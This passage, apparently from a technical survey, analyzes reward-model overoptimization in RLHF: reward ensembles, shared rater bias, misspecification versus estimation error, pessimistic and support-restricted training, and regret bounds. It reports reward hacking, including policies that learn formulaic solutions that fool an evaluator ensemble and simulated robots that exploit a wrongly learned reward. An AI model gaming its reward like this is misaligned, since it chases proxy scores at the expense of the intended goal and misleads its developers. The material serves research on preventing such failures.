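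The two studies also used different models, tasks and training lengths, and neither compared human and synthetic labels with everything else held constant. The labels are the most likely explanation for the different conclusions, but the studies don't establish that they are the cause.

### What a larger ensemble converges to

In their Theorem 3, Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that each ensemble member is an independent draw from some distribution of training runs. Let r̄ be the average reward over that distribution. They prove that as the number of members n increases, the policy optimized against the ensemble's average score earns an intended reward that approaches that of the policy optimized against r̄. The expected difference shrinks like 1/√n.

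A large ensemble therefore leads to the best policy available under the KL penalty if r̄ equals the intended reward. If r̄ is biased, the ensemble converges at the same rate to the policy for the biased reward. In the earlier example, even an infinite ensemble whose members share the raters' bias towards padding would lose as much intended reward as a single model trained on unlimited comparisons from those raters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the theorem explains the shared exploits on human labels, but they ran no ensemble experiments.

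What r̄ includes depends on how the members differ. If they all train on one dataset, r̄ also includes that dataset's sampling error. In the three-response example, reward models that can give each response any score would all overrate C after training on the same four unlucky comparisons, whatever their seeds. Because the models would agree, their disagreement would not reveal this error, even though it comes purely from scarce data. So shared errors are not always due to misspecification, and collecting more data can remove some errors that disagreement misses.

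Bootstrapping exposes this kind of luck by training each member on a different random resample of the comparisons. But with the 10,000 comparisons of A and B, the members' estimates of B's lead would barely vary, so they would not reveal the label bias.

### The part of the error that disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error algebraically. In the simplest version of their model, the score that judge j gives a response is its true quality plus a shared error c and an individual error u_j, all on a common scale. The errors are independent of one another and average zero. With J judges,

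variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores for one response. The shared error is absent from the second formula because it shifts every score by the same amount. The individual errors appear in both formulas, but averaging reduces their effect on the panel's score.

Consider two panels of five judges. Every judge has an error variance of 1.25, but in one panel most of the error is shared.

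| | Mostly shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 1.00 | 0 |
| Variance of each individual error | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Variance of the panel's average error | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Equivalent number of independent judges | 1.2 | 5 |

The panel with one-fifth as much disagreement has more than four times the error variance, so a variance penalty would on average deduct five times as much from the more reliable panel's scores. Within either panel, disagreement can still flag a response that only one or two judges overrate.

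Afrin and Shihab also bound how far optimization can exploit the panel. If a policy chooses the highest-scoring of K candidates and the errors have light tails, the panel's score overstates the chosen response's quality by at most √(2v · log K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the panel's average error. With 100 candidates, the limit is 3.1 points for the panel with mostly shared errors and 1.5 for the independent panel. Adding infinitely many judges of the same kind would reduce the first limit only to 3.0, but the second to zero.

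### Why the scores can't identify the shared part

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can estimate the shared error without outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. Each score is the sum of the response's quality and the judge's error. For any function h that assigns a number to each response, one can add h to every response's supposed quality and subtract it from every judge's supposed error. This changes the shared error by h but leaves every score, and therefore every statistic computed from the scores, unchanged.

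For example, suppose three reward models score A at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and B at 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. In the Substance world, A and B deserve 1.0 and 1.4, and the models share no error. In the Padding world, A deserves 1.0 and B deserves 0.6, and every model overrates B by 0.8. Setting h to −0.8 for B and zero for A turns the first account into the second. (The proof also requires h to average zero over the responses, which only shifts both qualities by a constant.)

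The members' scores vary by the same small amount for both responses. B leads by 0.4 whether the developer uses the average, the lowest score or the average minus a variance penalty. Unlike the earlier two-world argument, which concerned raters' choices, this version concerns the scores themselves, so it also applies to judges that were never trained on human comparisons.

The error that real reward models share is difficult to measure. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the outside measure of quality looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. In one of their tests, four learned judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, but the measure of quality was another learned judge, whose own mistakes may have made the four seem to share more error than they did.

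Another test avoided this problem by using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, a small language model wrote 32 candidate solutions and a panel of judges chose one. Averaging five judges' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen solutions. Neither the worst-case rule nor a penalty for disagreement clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the model's attempts were correct, so the test had little power to distinguish between rules.

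### How closely disagreement tracks error

Disagreement can also be a poor guide to errors that ensemble members don't all share. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model, giving each member a new final layer and a bootstrapped sample. They first used disagreement to choose which summary comparisons people should label. After 4,096 labels, the reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

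That failure could have several causes. For instance, if all comparisons are about equally informative, no method of choosing them can help much. Gleave and Irving therefore tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its choice probabilities as the truth, and used it to label a smaller dataset for the ensembles, so that they could compare each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was at most 0.36, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones.

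Label bias was zero in this test too, so the weak correlation shows that disagreement can miss much of the error that arises between the labels and the reward model. The correlation rose modestly with more ensemble members and larger models. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they were fine-tuned from one pretrained model, and the later results with different pretraining runs support this explanation. But the test used ordinary summaries, so it doesn't show how disagreement behaves on the output of a heavily optimized policy.

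*RewardUQ* compares several current methods for estimating uncertainty, including ensembles that share one language model and differ only in the small networks on top of it. Model size and the starting model affected the results most. The paper recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. Most earlier work started from a generic pretrained model.

The paper scores each method against held-out human preferences. A method does well if its confidence intervals for two responses don't overlap and the rater preferred the response that the method ranked higher. Like any test on held-out comparisons, this test can't reveal a bias that the raters share.

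### A claim that conservatism backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative training makes later overoptimization worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimization at penalty strengths of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then optimized each version against the average score of three reward models while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the penalty increased.

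This experiment doesn't test pessimism in the sense used here, because the penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy regardless of how uncertain the reward is. The researchers measured disagreement among the three reward models but did not subtract it from the reward. The penalty setting also changed the strength of the KL penalty in the later stage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the earlier training.

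The evidence for the claimed effect is also weak. With only three settings and no reported repeats, a perfectly increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. The damage measure adds up only the periods when the proxy reward, relative to its starting value, exceeds accuracy relative to its own. The difference was negative for most of training, and the measure ignores those periods. In the least conservative run, the difference reached about −3 million, which could happen if the starting accuracy was zero and the formula divided by a tiny constant.

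The results also conflict with the proposed mechanism. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strong penalty makes the policy's responses less varied and moves them outside the reward models' training data. The variety was nearly the same at all three settings, and the responses moved slightly closer to the training data as the penalty increased.

### Four evaluators that failed together

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) provide clearer evidence of shared error under strong optimization. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to solve GSM8K problems without using the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes".

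When the model evaluated its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. After much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or stating that it was the only logical conclusion.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Different developers had built these models, so the ensemble was more varied than one whose members differ only in random seed. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed again. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly even when the answer was wrong.

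The researchers did not test the worst-case rule or a variance penalty, but averaging log probabilities already gives a single very low probability considerable influence. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%, whereas an ordinary average would be about 75%. So if one evaluator had given "Yes" a very low probability for the formulaic solutions, their reward would have been substantially lower.

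None of these evaluators learned its judgements from a preference dataset collected for the task, so more comparisons of the same kind could not have prevented the collapse. In a separate self-evaluation experiment, the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

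## How to classify errors far outside the preference data

Strong optimization leads a policy to produce responses that almost never appear in the preference data. A reward model can be badly wrong about these responses even if raters make no mistakes. Some researchers call this estimation error because labels on those responses would correct it, while others call it misspecification because more comparisons from the same source would not.

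The survey by Liu and colleagues refers to both misspecification and estimation error. It calls reward hacking "decision-making under model misspecification", and a few sentences later warns of optimization "amplifying estimation error into large policy regret". Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, instead treats reward hacking as distribution shift, in which the policy moves to a region where labels are scarce and the reward model has to extrapolate.

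Splitting the total error into estimation error and misspecification doesn't settle how to classify errors far outside the preference data. The split relies on the best-in-class reward, the function in the model class that best predicts raters' choices on the kinds of pairs in the data. If a response never appears in those pairs, its score has no effect on the predictions. Several functions may then predict equally well but score that response differently, and the size of the estimation error depends on which of them is treated as best in class. The data constrain an unseen response's score only through the way the reward model links it to the scores of other responses.

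### One dataset, three reward models

Suppose again that answers of 100, 200 and 300 words deserve scores of 0, 1 and 0. Raters have no bias, but they compare only 100-word answers with 200-word ones. A developer could fit three different reward models to these comparisons:

- **Separate scores:** each length has its own score, unrelated to the others.
- **Peak:** the reward is highest at 200 words and falls equally fast on both sides. Only the steepness is unknown. This model contains the true reward.
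- **Line:** the reward is a constant times the length. This model does not contain the true reward.

The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the lead of a 300-word answer over a 200-word one, assuming raters prefer the 200-word answer to the 100-word one at the expected rate of 73%. The true lead is −1.

| Reward model | 10 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
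| Separate scores | Any value | Any value | Any value |
| Peak | −2.40 to 0.40 | −1.44 to −0.56 | −1.04 to −0.96 |
| Line | −0.40 to 2.40 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

The peak and the line fit the comparisons equally well, since each has one adjustable number and can match the raters' choice rate exactly. They also predict held-out comparisons of 100-word and 200-word answers equally well.

One pessimistic policy writes 200 words unless the whole interval favours 300. It never switches to 300 with separate scores or the peak. With the line, more data makes the policy worse, because it writes 200 words after ten comparisons but switches to 300 after a hundred and loses a full point.

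### Separate scores: the data never reach the response

Zhao proves that no learner can guarantee low error in a region its data never reach. Zhao compares two worlds whose correct labels are opposite in that region and the same everywhere else. The data are the same in both worlds, so the learner makes the same predictions, and each prediction in the region is wrong in one of the two. The learner is therefore wrong on at least half of the region in at least one world.

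This resembles the argument about the Padding and Substance worlds, except that here a few labels on the missing responses would show which world is real.

Language models give almost every response some probability, so few responses are strictly out of reach of the preference data. But if the reference policy writes a response once in a billion samples, a dataset of 100,000 pairs has only about a 0.02% chance of containing it, and developers would need about 500 million pairs to see it once on average. With unlimited data, the reward model's error on that response would disappear, so it is estimation error by definition, but no realistic dataset sampled from the same policy would remove it.

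Pessimism suits this situation because the interval for the unseen response's reward stays as wide as the range of possible rewards. A policy that chooses responses by their lower bounds therefore avoids that response.

### What unlimited preferences leave undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which features of a reward function remain ambiguous after unlimited data. They study agents that act over many steps and earn a reward for each transition, a move from one state to another by some action. Raters choose between trajectories, which are sequences of transitions, according to the Bradley–Terry model.

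If raters compare every possible fragment of a trajectory, their choices determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Only the rewards of impossible transitions remain free. If raters compare only complete trajectories from the agent's starting states, two ambiguities remain:

- Transitions that the agent can't reach from a starting state may have any reward.
- A reward function may include extra terms that cancel over a whole trajectory. These terms have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state, the agent moves from s to s′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Their discounted sum is −Φ at the starting state. If Φ is the same at all starting states, the extra terms add the same constant to every trajectory and change no comparison.

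Ambiguity does harm only if the reward functions that fit the data lead to different behaviour. The cancelling terms are harmless because they leave the best policy unchanged, and unreachable transitions are harmless while they stay unreachable. But Skalse and colleagues conclude that if developers use the learned reward in an environment with very different reachable states, the reward "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm". Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to select some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

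Optimizing a language model has a similar effect, even though the environment stays the same, because it makes responses common that the reference policy would almost never produce. The theorems also assume that raters compare every reachable trajectory many times. A real dataset contains only sampled responses, so it leaves more of the reward function undetermined.

Noise in the labels helps identify the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often raters choose one response over another shows the size of the reward gap. If raters always choose the better response, their choices show only the order. The order is enough to pick the best of n responses, but not to decide whether a likely small gain is worth an unlikely large loss. Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels in their main experiments.

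Skalse and colleagues assume that the data come from the process the learning algorithm expects. They note that this assumption will rarely hold perfectly and leave misspecification to later work.

### The peak: other comparisons determine the score

The peak model's only unknown is its steepness, so comparisons of short answers also determine the scores of long ones. Comparing a 100-word answer with a 200-word answer provides as much information about the score of a 300-word answer as comparing a 200-word answer with a 300-word answer would.

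*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) proves a general version of this result. In its setting, a model is trained on one distribution of inputs and tested on another, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If the model class contains the true relation, maximum likelihood on the original data does as well on the new inputs as any method could, up to a constant factor. The excess prediction loss shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The bound depends on whether the data determine the parameters, so it can hold even for inputs that the training distribution never produces.

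The data must still vary in every direction that matters. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, the model class contained the true reward, but the weight on the first feature stayed uncertain because only one comparison involved it.

Ge and colleagues argue that their assumption is increasingly realistic because large models can represent almost any relation. This flexibility makes it more likely that a reward model can represent the true reward, but it also leaves more of the model's scores undetermined where data are missing. The peak model determines the score of a 300-word answer only because it rules out every other shape. A network that could also represent the line, or a separate score for each length, could fit the same comparisons with many different scores for that answer. Accordingly, the theorem applies only once the number of examples exceeds a threshold that grows with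 the number of parameters.

### The line: confidence in a wrong extrapolation

When a line is fitted to a quadratic curve, the interval narrows around the wrong answer as the data grows. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes a result from 2000 about models like this, which cannot represent the true relation. Maximum likelihood finds the best fit for the training inputs, which can differ drastically from the best fit for the inputs the model later faces.

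Bayesian uncertainty estimates have the same problem. In an example from *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Moment Condition Models* (2016), a parameter's true value was 0, but the model imposed a false restriction. As the number of observations grew from 250 to 5,000, the estimated distribution narrowed around −0.056.

Training can select a function with large errors on rare responses even when the model class contains one that is nearly right everywhere. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves this for models that learn numerical scores by least squares. Suppose one candidate function is wrong by 0.05 on every response, and another is exactly right on 99% of the training distribution and wrong by 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Both have an average squared error of 0.0025. If the second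 candidate's error on the 1% is even slightly smaller than 0.5, least squares with unlimited data selects it. A policy that then produces only responses from that 1% faces errors almost ten times as large as with the first candidate.

Amortila and colleagues propose comparing each pair of candidates only on inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold. This stops the second candidate from offsetting its large errors with small gains elsewhere. The method works because a good candidate exists, so it would help little in the length example, where even the best line is wrong by half a point somewhere. Lee and colleagues prove that if the true reward can lie outside the class, then in the worst case part of any learner's loss remains however much data it has.

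### When the policy itself is the limited model

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows the same dependence on the data in preference learning. DPO's reward is implicit in the policy, so it can represent only rewards that correspond to some setting of the policy's parameters. With unlimited, unbiased comparisons, DPO finds the representable reward closest to the true one, weighting each pair of responses in proportion to how often raters compared it.

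In the paper's example, Responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. Training can adjust only one number, which raises the probability of Response 1 and lowers that of Response 2, or does the reverse. The table shows the result of training on unlimited comparisons of a single pair, with DPO's penalty weight β set to 2.

| Pair that raters compare | Probability of Response 2, the best | Average true reward |
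|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 2.00 |
| Responses 1 and 3 | 19% | 1.88 |
| Responses 1 and 2 | 42% | 2.09 |
| Responses 2 and 3 | 67% | 2.42 |

Raters correctly prefer Response 1 to Response 3. Training on this preference raises the probability of Response 1, but the policy can do that only by making the best response less likely. The policy ends up worse than before training, even though there is no rater error or sampling error. None of the three responses is rare under the reference policy, so the failure comes from which pairs raters compared. To address this, Gopalan and colleagues add adjustable terms to the training loss, which enlarges the set of rewards that DPO can fit.

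### Robots that learned the wrong feature

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies such failures in simulated robots. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that only correlates with what matters. The researchers trained a small neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 comparisons of robot behaviour, labeled using a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

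| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so the results come from an error in the reward rather than poor policy training.

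In most of the training data for the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The two measures are nearly equivalent in front of the face. Behind the head, the signed difference becomes negative, so the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves away from the mouth.

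This error looks like the line's, but a network of this kind can represent a distance as easily as a signed difference, so its class probably contained the true reward, or something close to it. The data did little to distinguish the right function from the wrong one, and training happened to settle on the wrong one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a similar case from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. More levels of the same kind would fit both goals equally well.

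The number of comparisons also overstates how much the robot data covered. It equals the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, which suggests that the comparisons reused a few hundred recordings. More labels on the same recordings could not show what happens behind the patient's head.

High test accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels on the training behaviour, but further from it on the behaviour of the optimized policies.

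The scratching task is harder to classify. Collecting more data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. The network had all the information it needed, but success depended on a complicated combination of contact, movement and force. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch. The network may have been unable to represent this combination, or training may have failed to find it.

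### Which data one imagines adding

In the length example, whether an error counts as estimation error depends on the extra data one has in mind.

| Reward model | Effect of more comparisons of 100 and 200 words | Effect of adding comparisons with 300-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | The error remains | The error disappears |
| Peak | The error disappears | The error disappears |
| Line | The error remains | The error changes but doesn't disappear |

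The error with separate scores counts as misspecification, like the error with the line, if one imagines more data from the same source, but as estimation error, like the error with the peak, if one imagines data from anywhere. Both terms describe the same facts. The choice between them matters mainly for planning data collection, where it is clearer to name the responses that need labels.

The label also doesn't predict whether pessimism will work. Separate scores and the line have the same label under the first description, but a pessimistic policy avoids the 300-word answer with separate scores and chooses it with the line. This is because the uncertainty set for separate scores still contains the true reward after any number of comparisons, while the set for the line never does. Whether the learner's uncertainty set contains the true reward is therefore a better guide to whether pessimism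 will work.

This question concerns the set of functions the algorithm uses, which can be much smaller than the set the network could represent. If all five networks in an ensemble learned to reward the signed difference in the feeding task, their scores would agree for positions behind the patient's head, even though a network that rewarded distance would fit the data about as well. Differences between training runs make such agreement less likely, but Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble members still mostly agreed in rewarding lists. A flexible architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty estimate includes the truth.

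### Keeping the policy to supported responses

Another approach avoids the question by keeping the policy away from responses unlike those in the data, however confident the reward model is about them. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, do this one token at a time:

1. While training the reward model, they also train it to predict the next token of the responses in the preference data.
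2. They call a token supported if this prediction gives it a probability above zero, given the preceding text.
3. During reinforcement learning, they set the estimated value of every unsupported token to the lowest possible return. Supported tokens keep their ordinary estimates, except where they might lead to unsupported ones.

Dai and colleagues prove that the idealized method improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best policy, according to the reward being optimized, that uses only supported tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't protect against errors in that reward's scores for supported responses.

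They tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, 30,000 comparisons and proxies of three sizes. With every proxy, the method's gold score kept rising and ended higher than the alternatives' scores. The alternatives included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, and most of them overoptimized. The new method also stayed effective at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already declined. This fits the view that distance from the reference policy is a poor measure of where the reward model is reliable.

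Dai and colleagues also measured the proxy's accuracy on pairs of responses, one generated during training and one from the initial model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the response generated during training was supported and 58.1% when it was not. Missing data may not explain the whole gap. Unsupported responses became more common as optimization continued, so the policy was also more likely to have selected them because the proxy overrated them.

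In the length example, a working support restriction would exclude 300-word answers under all three reward models, including the linear one. But if the true reward did rise in a straight line, extrapolation would have been right, and the restriction would exclude a 300-word answer whose true reward is a full point higher.

The restriction also depends on an accurate estimate of support. A network produces that estimate and has to extrapolate once the preceding text is unusual. A long answer could consist entirely of plausible next tokens and still be far longer than anything in the data. Tien and colleagues tried a related idea on their robots, using a learned penalty for behaviour unlike the training data. The policies exploited the penalty as well and performed even worse.

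Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model and treat failures to capture preferences as a separate problem. The padded response B from the earlier example is a case of that problem. It makes up half of the reference policy's output, so every token in it has ample support, and the restriction would not stop a policy from choosing it.

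## What the regret bounds guarantee when rewards are misspecified or labels corrupted

The theorems behind pessimism assume that the reward model can represent the true reward and that raters' choices reflect it. Without these assumptions, pessimism still bounds a policy's regret (how much less reward it earns than a policy developers want to match), but the bound no longer falls to zero as comparisons accumulate.

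### An inequality that holds for any error

Suppose developers know how large the fitted reward's errors typically are on the reference policy's responses. Three steps show how large the average error can be on a new policy's responses:

1. Let w be the new policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's. The average error under the new policy equals the average of w times the error under the reference policy.
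2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two factors' average squares.
3. The average of w² under the reference policy equals the average of w under the new policy, which is the coverage coefficient C.

Therefore, ignoring the sign of the error,

average error under the new policy ≤ √( C × mean squared error on reference responses )

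None of these steps depends on the cause of the error, so the inequality covers scarce data, class error and label bias. In the earlier padding example, the reference policy gives the concise response A and the padded response B equally often. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted reward is correct for A and 0.8 too high for B, so the mean squared error is 0.32. A policy that always gives B has C = 2, and the inequality limits its average error to √0.64 = 0.8, which equals its actual error. Because the inequality describes the worst case for a given C, the limit is also 0.8 for a policy that always gives A, although that policy's error is zero.

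Limiting C therefore gives some protection against misspecification as well as scarce data. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the highest-scoring fraction of the reference policy's responses, rely on a similar limit.

### The loss that remains with unlimited data

Let s be the typical (root-mean-square) estimation error on reference responses and e the typical misspecification error. The total mean squared error is at most twice s² + e². Ignoring such constants, a well-tuned pessimistic policy has a regret of at most

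√( C(s² + e²) )

where C is the coverage coefficient of the policy that developers hope to match. More comparisons shrink s² in proportion to 1/n but leave e² unchanged. The table uses C = 9 and e = 0.1, and starts from a dataset that gives an s of 0.3.

| Size of the dataset | Estimation error s | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 100 times larger | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 times larger | 0.003 | 0.30 |

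The first hundredfold increase cuts the limit by two-thirds, and the second cuts what is left by about 4%. The limit never falls below e√C, which is 0.3 here. Developers can lower this minimum only by reducing e or by aiming for a policy closer to the reference policy. With a C of 4, for example, the minimum would be 0.2, but the best policy with that C may be less useful.

The regret bound can't go below this amount, but the actual regret can be smaller. The misspecification may add no regret if it doesn't change which responses score highest.

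### Where the penalty should stop shrinking

Huang and colleagues' method subtracts a penalty of β times C from the reward, and their best β shrinks like 1/√n. That rule assumes all the error is estimation error. When some of it comes from misspecification, the penalty keeps weakening as n grows, even after the error has stopped falling.

The right stopping point follows from their limit on the total loss, with the total error t in place of the estimation error, where t² = s² + e²:

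t√C* + βC* + t²/(4β)

As before, C* is the coverage coefficient of the policy that developers hope to match. The limit is smallest when

β = √(s² + e²) / (2√C*)

As data accumulate, this weight levels off at e/(2√C*). In the example with C* = 9 and e = 0.1, it should never fall below about 0.017.

Developers who ignore misspecification would use s/(2√C*) instead. The limit on regret then becomes √C* · (t + s + e²/(2s)), and its last term grows without bound as s approaches zero. The next table compares the two rules. Its limits are about twice those in the previous table because they include the constants.

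| Estimation error s | Limit if β keeps shrinking | Limit if β levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.003 | 5.31 | 0.60 |

Under the shrinking rule, the guarantee is strongest when s is about 58% of e, and collecting more data after that point weakens it. Actual regret can't exceed the range of possible rewards, so the bound of 5.31 means only that the guarantee has become useless.

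Stopping β from falling below a certain level limits the damage from misspecification but doesn't correct the reward. In the padding example, e is 0.57 and C* is 2, so β should stop falling at 0.2. At that level, the chi-squared penalty alone produces a policy that gives B 75% of the time and loses 0.3 of intended reward compared with always giving A. Once β falls to 0.1, the policy always gives B and loses 0.4. Even an infinitely strong penalty would only restore the reference policy, which loses 0.2.

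Developers have to supply e themselves, but a rough guess is good enough. Setting β to twice or half its best value raises the regret bound by only an eighth.

### Errors that are small everywhere

The factor √C appears because e measures only the average size of the error. If the fitted reward were within ζ of the intended reward on every response, no policy's average error could exceed ζ, whatever its C.

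Standard training can miss such a reward function, as the earlier example from Amortila and colleagues showed. Their general result assumes that the class contains a function within ζ of the truth everywhere. They measure the shift between training and use by the largest probability ratio for any response, C_max, instead of the average ratio. They prove that the mean squared error of least squares after the shift is at most on the order of

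C_max · ζ² + C_max · log(N)/n

where N is the number of functions in the class. The first term doesn't shrink with n, and they construct cases in which unlimited data leave an error arbitrarily close to it.

Their alternative, which compares candidate functions only where their predictions differ substantially, replaces the first term with 17ζ². In the earlier example, where the policy produces only responses from a neglected 1% of the training distribution, C_max is 100 and ζ is 0.05. Least squares can have a typical error of up to 0.5, while the alternative's limit is about 0.21. Because of the factor of 17, the alternative's guarantee is better only for large shifts. Amortila and colleagues say the method doesn't appear computationally tractable as written, so developers can't simply apply it to a neural network.

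The result extends to agents that act over many steps and learn from a fixed dataset. For these agents, the regret that remains with unlimited data falls from order ζ√C_max to order ζ. But if the best function in the class is close to the truth only on average, no method that picks a function from the class can always avoid the √C_max factor. The improvement therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the error is uniformly small, and nobody has shown that reward models satisfy it on the strange responses that strong optimization finds.

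### A coverage measure that relies on the model class

C can be very large even when the data determine the reward well, so some theories use a smaller measure. In *Taming the Monster Every Context*, Qin and Zhang (2026) study contextual bandits, in which a learner repeatedly sees a prompt, chooses a response and receives a reward. For any two functions in the model class, they divide the square of the functions' average disagreement under the new policy by the functions' mean squared disagreement on the data. They call the largest such ratio coverage, apart from a small constant in the denominator. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, coverage is never larger than C.

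This measure can be misleading if the class doesn't contain the true reward function. Take the earlier reward model that fits a line to comparisons of 100-word and 200-word answers. If two such lines differ by some amount on the lead of a 200-word answer over a 100-word one, they differ by the same amount on the lead of a 300-word answer over a 200-word one. The ratio for these leads is therefore 1, which suggests perfect coverage, but the fitted line in that example was exactly right on the data and wrong by 2 points about the 300-word answer. C is infinite here because the data contain no 300-word answers, which correctly indicates that no guarantee is possible.

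Qin and Zhang write that their framework can also handle misspecification and corrupted rewards under additional assumptions. For a related measure of coverage, Amortila and colleagues cite earlier lower bounds showing that amplification of misspecification error is unavoidable, even when the function class contains a function close to the true one everywhere.

### Bounds for training with a KL penalty

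Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, derive a different floor for bandits trained with a KL penalty of strength λ. They assume that some function in the class is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. After T rounds, the total regret is at most on the order of

(1/λ) · ( d · log(NT/δ) + Tζ² )

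Here d measures how much the learner must explore before it can predict the rewards of new responses, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The first part grows slowly with T, so the average regret per round settles at about ζ²/λ.

The reward error is squared in the regret bound because the KL penalty smooths the policy's response to it. A small error shifts the policy only slightly, and near the optimum a slight shift adds very little regret. Regret here is the shortfall in reward minus the KL penalty, not in reward alone.

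The advantage disappears under strong optimization, when λ is small. With ζ = 0.1, the floor is about 0.01 at λ = 1, 0.1 at λ = 0.1 and 1 at λ = 0.01. By a much simpler argument, the best policy for any reward function within ζ of the truth loses at most 2ζ, or 0.2 here. The squared floor improves on this bound only when λ is larger than about ζ/2.

The algorithm is optimistic instead of pessimistic. It adds a bonus to the estimated rewards of uncertain responses so that the policy tries them and collects their rewards, and it adds ζ to this bonus. Hong, Wang and colleagues assume ζ is known, though they suggest running copies of the algorithm with different guesses for ζ. Their theorem covers numerical rewards, and they leave comparisons and heavy-tailed errors to later work.

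### Labels that flip at random

Mistakes in the labels have very different effects depending on whether they cancel out. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, analyze versions of χPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, for faulty labels. In one setting, a mechanism that protects raters' privacy flips each label with probability p. The regret is then at most on the order of

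κ · (1/(1 − 2p)) · √( log(N/δ) / n )

where κ depends on the range of rewards and on √C. Random flips multiply the estimation error but leave no floor. If a quarter of labels flip, the factor is 2, and developers need four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If 40% flip, the factor is 5 and they need 25 times as many.

The training loss has to include the flip rate. Developers know this rate when they add the noise themselves, but they would have to estimate it when the noise comes from careless raters. If they ignore it, the estimated reward gaps shrink. With a quarter of labels flipped, a true gap of 1 point is estimated as 0.47.

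### Labels that an adversary corrupts

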